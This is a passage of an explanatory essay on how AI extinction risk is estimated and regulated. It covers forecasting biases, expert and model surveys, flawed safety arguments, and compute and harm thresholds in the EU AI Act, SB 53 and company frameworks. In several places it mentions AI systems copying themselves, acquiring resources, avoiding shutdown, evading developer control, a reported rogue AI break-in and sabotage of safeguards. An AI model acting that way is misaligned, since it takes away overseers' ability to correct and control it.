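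Later researchers could not always reproduce this unpacking effect. In 2004 Steven Sloman and colleagues asked people for a single probability but added examples to the description, such as "England, France, or some other European country" in place of "a European country". Support theory, Tversky and Koehler's explanation of the effect, predicted that estimates would generally rise, but typical examples made no difference and unusual ones lowered the estimates. The effect is more dependable when people rate each part separately and someone adds up the answers. If the 2004 result applies to AI, a warning that illustrates extinction with paperclips or swarms of tiny robots might make extinction seem less likely than one with no examples.

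The likely error therefore depends on the question. Someone judging a single vivid scenario will probably rate it too high. Someone judging the total risk from a short list of pathways will probably allow too little for what the list omits, which worsens the problem that any such list may be incomplete. Someone who adds up separate ratings may overestimate the total, especially if the categories overlap.

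A recent study of AI risks shows how large the last problem could be. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks over three rounds. The experts could read one another's anonymous reasons and revise their answers. For 18 of the risks, their average probability of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 was more than 10% if organisations and governments carried on as usual. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

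Those 18 risks aren't independent. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If the risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 85%. Because they aren't, the experts' answers imply only that the overall probability is at least 21.5%, the figure for dangerous capabilities alone, though it may be much higher. Asking a separate group of experts for one overall probability would help show how much the division into 24 parts had raised the estimates.

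### When the safety argument is wrong

Detail can also give false reassurance. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound, and its authors may have made a mistake. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

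P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million, so the risk is a thousand times higher than the report's figure. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals.

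The main test case was particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, some people feared that it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could turn the whole Earth into more strange matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays, which are natural high-speed particles, cause similar collisions all the time, and the stars have survived them. From this they calculated a risk of less than two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is more than a million times the risk they had calculated.

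It did contain an error. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only observe a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety. They corrected for this and found a risk below one in a trillion per year, which made the collider look safer than it had before the correction.

The later safety study for the Large Hadron Collider used detail better. This time, people feared that the collider would make a black hole. The study argued that any such black hole would evaporate at once. If that was wrong, the black hole probably could not lose its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged black holes on Earth without doing harm. If that was also wrong, any black hole that could destroy the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still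 see. An argument that depends on a chain of thirty steps can fail at any of them, but here each argument protects against the failure of the one before. Three independent arguments that each had a 1% chance of being flawed would all be flawed only one time in a million, though arguments that rely on the same physics are not fully independent.

Ord and colleagues still wanted more work before the collider started. If people would accept an expected 1,000 deaths, and the safety argument had only one chance in 10,000 of being seriously flawed, then with 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Nobody had tried to show that it was. No human argument is reliable enough to support a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, the figure that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the study's authors, had given, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific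 Research* (2017).

However, a flaw in a safety argument doesn't make disaster likely, since people often give bad arguments for true conclusions. The forum post *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* uses the example of someone who may have misunderstood how a lottery works. A given player's real chances are as likely to be lower than that person thinks as higher, so the possible misunderstanding is no reason to expect the player to win.

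Critics of the collider paper asked whether the same reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove it won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that dropping a pencil has no plausible mechanism for destroying the world, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous. They therefore need at least the outline of a mechanism to decide which tiny risks deserve attention.

Applied to AI, the formula shows how little a detailed argument may contribute. Suppose a developer argues that the risk from its system is 0.01%, but the argument has a 20% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is 5%. The full risk is about 1%, nearly all of it from the possibility of a flaw. The formula also lowers the estimates in confident warnings. If an argument puts the risk of extinction at 95% but has a 40% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is 5%, the full risk is 59%. To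 give 90%, as MIRI's leaders do, someone has to be very sure of the argument as well as its conclusion.

### Asking researchers and forecasters

Most published estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI come without any argument to check. The largest collection comes from surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

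Grace and colleagues also gave different versions of the extinction question to different researchers. Those asked about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" gave a median probability of 5%. Those asked about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI gave a median of 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so the second figure shouldn't be higher. The answers follow the same pattern as the forecasts about Poland, in which naming a cause made the event seem more likely.

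| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---:|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through inability to control AI | 10% |
| AI experts in a tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Generalist forecasters with strong records, in that tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Nearly the same as the first question | 40–60% |
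| 241 language models, 2026 | The same as the first question | 10% |

The Harvard figure, from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), shows how much estimates depend on who is asked, since people who go to an event about extinction are likely to be worried about it already. The organisers also changed the question slightly and offered ranges instead of a blank space.

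Critics suspect a milder version of the same problem in the surveys of researchers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objects to how the survey framed its questions. AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, replies in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. If 40% of those who answered saw at least a 10% risk, and worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as the rest, the true share would be roughly 18%. Such a strong effect seems unlikely for a survey about AI progress in general, and even 18% would be a substantial minority. The share seems to have grown since. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that more than half of the 1,580 researchers in a 2024 survey put the risk at 10% or more.

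Forecasters at least have a record that others can check. The 2022 tournament had 169 participants, a mix of experts and superforecasters (people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests). When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. For example, the superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3%, and the experts 8.6%, to an AI system reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when one did.

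Across all the questions that had been settled, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the individual forecasters did no better than assuming that nothing would change. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their views on long-term risk. Accuracy over three years has therefore not yet helped to show whether the experts' higher estimates of extinction by 2100 are right.

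### Why forecasters disagree

The two sides might still disagree if they explained their reasoning in full. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people who disagreed about the danger worked together in April and May 2023 to discover why. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. After weeks of discussion, neither side had moved much towards the other.

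They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow a gap of about 20 percentage points by only 1 point. Explaining the disagreement in detail had clarified it but had not reduced it much.

The two sides' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would have severe effects on humanity within 1,000 years, such as extinction or a major fall in population or well-being. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) treats this as one of the most thought-provoking results. Much of the disagreement was apparently about how soon AI would transform the world, and a sceptic who expects that to take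 centuries can also expect people to have that long to prepare.

More recent results show that agreement can be misleading too. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for human researchers. The models referred to surveys or experts in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks they are probably repeating what people have written. Their agreement is therefore very little evidence about the risk. Giving the models more time to reason barely changed their best guesses but raised the upper end of their plausible range.

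### What a number is worth without a scenario

A percentage alone often omits the conditions needed to interpret it. In autumn 2026, Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covered the next decade, while Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if governments did not regulate AI and companies did not agree to slow down. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), which collects these estimates, notes that they rest on different assumptions. Irving and Williams might therefore agree completely about the danger despite giving different figures.

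In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen dislikes the phrase "probability of doom" because, he says, people's choices can make disaster almost inevitable or extremely unlikely. He complains that staff at AI companies quote their own probabilities as if they had no influence over the result. Forecasters can avoid this problem by giving a separate probability for each choice, such as 30% if companies race and 5% if they slow down. A government can use such a forecast, and making it requires only the outline of a scenario.

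Scenarios can cause confusion if they contain too much detail. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, and *Introducing LEAP* originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, beats every human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer. For all four to have a 23% chance of happening together, each would need, on average, about a 69% chance given the ones before it. A reader objected that the summary misreported what the experts had been asked, and the institute revised it. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the panel's latest round asks a simpler question, about the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity.

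Narayanan and Kapoor would not base policy on any of these numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) had already defended using them, because risk managers always have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities when they can't avoid a choice. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching. The engineers had no large trials to draw on either, but they could name the part they feared would fail, a rubber seal that stiffened in the cold. The example therefore also shows how much identifying a mechanism strengthens a warning.

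One way to test how precise an estimate needs to be is to change it and see whether the decision changes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models companies that race to build advanced AI, and takes the probability of catastrophe at full speed as an input. When that input is 75%, racing leads to a probability of catastrophe 69 percentage points higher than coordination does. When it is 25%, the difference is 21 points. Coordination is safer in both cases, so choosing the safer option doesn't require settling the probability, but deciding how much to sacrifice for coordination does. The probability also matters when choosing between two possible changes to the companies' incentives, because their ranking in the model reverses between 75% and 25%.

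### When a convincing account would be a recipe

The most direct way to prove that someone could destroy the world is to explain how, but Nielsen points out that a complete and convincing explanation would help someone do it. This is another reason warnings about AI lack detail. He recalls an AI investor who complained that "doomers" never describe in convincing detail how things will go wrong. Nielsen understood the frustration but thought the vagueness was something to celebrate.

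He gives two other reasons why the case is hard to make. If a warning is convincing enough, people will act on it and the disaster may never happen. And a pathway that a person can describe in detail doesn't take superhuman intelligence to find, so the description can't show what only a superintelligence could do.

Even a hint can be an information hazard. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that he knew of a bomb design so simple that he was unwilling to describe it. According to *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025), McPhee's book then prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs of their own. Taylor's remark had let readers know that a simple design was worth looking for, even though he hadn't explained how to make one.

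In the same essay, Nielsen discusses a cult that asks a superintelligence for a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. He only outlines the biology and works through a sceptic's objections, such as that the virus might be impossible or that controls on laboratory equipment would stop the cult. Readers can judge most of this discussion without learning how to make a virus.

Critics answer that secrecy also protects weak claims from scrutiny. Anyone can say they know of a terrible danger and are too responsible to describe it, and outsiders can't tell whether that person is right, mistaken or bluffing. Nielsen concedes much of this when he says that all three of his obstacles would exist even if the fear of AI were "total baloney". An undisclosed pathway should therefore do little to raise anyone else's estimate of the risk.

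Secrecy is also a poor reason for some of the gaps. It is dangerous to publish a recipe for a virus, but not to publish an argument about why an AI would want to use one, or evidence about whether its developers could switch the AI off. Those are among the steps that critics doubt most. Someone with a pathway could show the dangerous parts to a few biologists or weapons specialists who are used to keeping secrets, and they could publish their verdict without the method. The organisers of the 2022 tournament took a similar precaution with a question about engineered pathogens. They kept it out of the main contest, where participants had to explain their reasoning to one another, and asked for the probabilities in a separate survey.

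## Whether rules can be written without naming the harm

Governments already regulate some dangerous substances by quantity. Anyone who keeps more than a set amount must follow the rules, and no official has to predict how an accident would happen. Supporters of the capability position want to regulate AI similarly, by computing power or ability. Other rules apply only to harms described in advance, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Most AI rules combine the two approaches.

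### Tonnes of chemicals and kilograms of plutonium

In July 1976 a chemical plant near the Italian town of Seveso released a cloud containing the highly poisonous chemical dioxin over people's homes. European countries responded with common rules for sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances. The current version is the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012). For chemicals in the most acutely toxic category, its lower-tier rules begin at 5 tonnes and its stricter upper-tier rules at 20. The thresholds are 50 and 200 tonnes for both the next category and liquefied flammable gases, so a tank holding a hundred tonnes of propane comes under the lower tier.

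A site may hold several toxic substances without exceeding the limit for any of them. Its operator therefore divides the amount of each substance, q, by the limit for that substance, Q, and adds the results. The rules apply if

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + … ≥ 1

A site with 3 tonnes from the most toxic category and 25 tonnes from the next has a total of 3/5 + 25/50, or 1.1, so it comes under the lower tier.

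These rules apply even if nobody has foreseen an accident, but the people who set the limits knew how the substances kill. The lower limit for ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can explode, ranges from 10 to 5,000 tonnes, depending on how easily each grade explodes or decomposes. The limit for methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, is 150 kilograms. The rules cover a newly invented chemical as soon as tests show that it is toxic enough. They can therefore cover an unforeseen accident or substance, but not a kind of danger that nobody knows how to test for.

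The operator of an upper-tier site must also write a safety report describing how major accidents could happen there. The quantity of dangerous substances at a site therefore determines whether its operator has to work out how accidents could happen.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, also works with quantities. The IAEA (2022) defines a "significant quantity" in its glossary as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors visit often enough to have a good chance of noticing if that much goes missing, and they don't need to know whether the government wants a bomb.

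These figures depend on knowing how a bomb works, and experts still disagree about them. An advisory group proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that if the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often and would struggle to pay for it. So a threshold can stay in use for decades partly because changing it is expensive.

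### The EU's computing threshold

The EU's AI Act has a threshold that looks much like these. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, part of the European Commission's online guide to the law, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. For a typical language model, a common approximation for the total is

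C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold, but training a model half that size on the same data is not.

The EU treats 10²⁵ operations as a sign that a model may be unusually capable. Unlike 8 kilograms of plutonium, that figure has no known relation to an amount of damage. A company can contest its model's classification as a systemic risk by showing that the model's capabilities don't present one, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also apply the classification to a model below the threshold. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* include the model's size and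 the quality of its data. The decision may also depend on how independently the model acts and which tools it can use, according to the AI Act Service Desk.

The law's definition of systemic risk is much broader than its computing threshold. In the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 3*, the definition includes "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if they can spread widely. It does not require an account of how the harm would happen, but it might not cover a harm that nobody could reasonably foresee.

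Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, accept a more detailed duty. They must assess four named dangers (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), look for others, and write scenarios for the risks they identify. The EU's approach is therefore much the same as its approach to chemical sites. A quantity brings a company under the rules, and the company must then describe how harm might happen.

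Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they go on the market. A model that escaped from a laboratory at that stage might fall outside the rules, however much computing power was used to train it.

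### California's list of disasters

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, also uses a numerical threshold. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it.

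The California Legislature defined that risk by its size and cause. It must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
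- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The last item fits the capability argument well because it describes how people would lose control of an AI but not how the AI would then hurt them. It could therefore cover an escaped superintelligence that killed people by a method nobody had imagined. The other items require a more detailed threat model. A developer doesn't have to assess a danger that fits none of the items. For example, the law might not cover an obedient AI that helped its owner take over a country, because the AI would not have evaded anyone's control.

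California's SB 53 lists loss of control as a danger, but that was not enough to bring the first serious incidents under the law. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. The law mostly requires companies to report incidents that have killed or injured someone, so it could miss the minor failures that might warn of a major one.

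In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a standard much like California's, but used to decide when the government may block a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. This standard agrees with Dario Amodei's view that strong government action needs concrete evidence.

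Gold (2026) reports in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the draft put Anthropic on the defensive. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. That is a serious objection to using a list of harms to limit a government's emergency powers. Omitting a harm from a list that only guides companies' research leaves a gap in that research, but if the list limits what officials may stop, they could see a new danger coming and have no authority to act.

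*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents recommendations that would let California order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement. A cap would restrict a way of developing AI without requiring anyone to say what the resulting system would do. But the recommendations describe recursive self-improvement as a model designing its successor "without human input", so a company could try to avoid the cap by having one employee approve each design. Officials would need a better measure, such as how much of the research people still understand and direct.

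### What the companies track

The leading AI companies have their own frameworks for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version of April 2025, is the most explicit about how much of an account it requires. OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if it meets five criteria:

1. It is plausible, meaning that someone can identify a causal pathway to severe harm.
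2. Tests can measure the capabilities that would make the harm possible.
3. The harm would be severe, with thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. The harm would be new, meaning that people could not already cause it in the same way, on the same scale or as cheaply.
5. The harm would happen at once, or nobody could remedy it.

This is close to the partial-account position. A warning that a superintelligence would find some unknown way to kill everyone fails the first criterion and probably the second. OpenAI separately lists research categories for dangers that might matter but don't yet qualify, including long-range autonomy and attempts by a model to undermine safeguards.

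However, OpenAI also tracks AI self-improvement, a capability rather than a way of hurting people. Its framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at the highest level of any tracked category until it has worked out what safeguards that level needs. OpenAI can therefore stop work over a danger even if it can't describe the final steps that lead to harm, provided it can measure the capability that creates the danger.

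Google DeepMind also starts by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then determines the minimum abilities a model would need to contribute to that harm. Anthropic's policy likewise sets thresholds for particular abilities and connects them to threat models.

| Company and version | Main areas with thresholds |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement |
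| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation, AI research, undermining human control |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research |

A company can act without proof that a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model gave significant help to people trying to make weapons. But Anthropic knew which danger it was trying to rule out, so it could test for that danger and choose suitable safeguards.

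When a harm is not on these lists, the company decides how to respond. For example, Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for hacking when the company restricted Claude Mythos Preview. A company can respond to an unexpected harm faster than a legislature can, but it can also change its own promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a central commitment not to train more powerful models without adequate safeguards, and promised instead to publish regular reports on the risks.

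### What each kind of trigger misses

A threshold in computing power is easy to apply because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins. California law requires an annual review of who is covered. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the review must consider, including whether developers can find out early if the law applies to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Computing power does quite well by these standards, whereas nobody can know before training whether a model will help someone make a virus.

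The weakness of the threshold is that it ages. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods were halving the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continues, the amount needed after t months is

C(t) = C(0) × 2^(−t/8)

After about 27 months, developers could match a model that once took 10²⁵ operations with one that took 10²⁴, well below the EU's threshold. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* addresses this problem by calling for officials to adjust the threshold and add capability tests.

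Computing also gets cheaper, so more companies cross the threshold. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training a model with 10²⁵ operations would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the technology investor David Sacks objected that the 10²⁵ threshold in Anthropic's draft would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley. The threshold can therefore come to cover ordinary models while missing efficient, dangerous ones.

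It is also a poor measure of concentrated intelligence. The count stops when training ends, so it is the same whether the owner runs ten copies of the model or ten million.

The EU defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which partly keeps the definition from becoming outdated as the technology advances. But the definition compares models with each other and doesn't measure how dangerous they are. If the best models became able to design deadly viruses, a slightly weaker model might be able to do so too and still fall outside the definition.

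Rules that name specific harms waste less effort on harmless models and tell testers what to look for. But they miss any harm the drafters left out, and legislators may narrow them further as the bill moves through the legislature. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 records several amendments that narrowed the bill. Legislators exempted risks posed by information already publicly available in much the same form, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

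A made-up example shows what the wider net has to achieve. Suppose a computing threshold covers 40 new models and a list of harms covers only three of them. If examining a model costs $5 million, the other 37 cost $185 million. Let p be the chance that one of those 37 causes an unlisted disaster, L the loss, and d the chance that the examination leads someone to prevent it. The wider rule is worth its cost if

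p × d × L > $185 million

For a loss of $100 billion, the examination is worth its cost only if p × d is above 0.185%, where p is the probability of an unforeseen disaster and d is the chance that the examination would prevent it. If d is 10%, p must be above 1.85%. Nobody knows p, but d deserves just as much attention, because inspectors who have no idea what to look for may examine the right model and still find nothing.

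This favours safeguards that work against many kinds of harm, such as protecting a model from theft, limiting what it can reach, and ensuring that people can switch it off. A quantity can reasonably trigger these safeguards, but tests for help with viruses or attacks on power grids need a description of the harm. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 on related grounds in *Trust but Verify*. Governments may entrench bad rules if they act too soon and leave people exposed if they wait, so the law requires companies to produce evidence that can guide later rules. Because reporting is a modest remedy, a government needs much less evidence to require it than to ban a model.

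### Fewer companies with more power

Any rule with a large fixed cost is easier for a large company to bear than for a small one. If compliance costs $10 million a year, it takes 2% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million and 20% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. Start-ups may give up or sell themselves to a bigger rival, so rules meant to prevent concentrated intelligence could increase it. An incumbent that helps to write the rules also has an obvious interest in the result.

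California's revenue limit reduces this problem by sparing smaller firms the heaviest duties. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* approves of the narrow scope if the state keeps its definition of a frontier model up to date. But revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. A small company could build a very capable one, particularly as training gets cheaper, and a generous exemption would then protect competition but reduce safety.

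The objection is stronger against licences and caps than against reporting. Licences determine who may build the most powerful systems, and a cap on self-improvement might preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it took effect. Emergency shutdown powers would also give officials great influence over the companies. Anyone worried about a coup would want courts and independent experts to check how officials and company owners used their power.

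Some of that power may come from models the public never sees. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to assess the catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models and send summaries to the state. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, which protects sensitive details but prevents outsiders from checking them.
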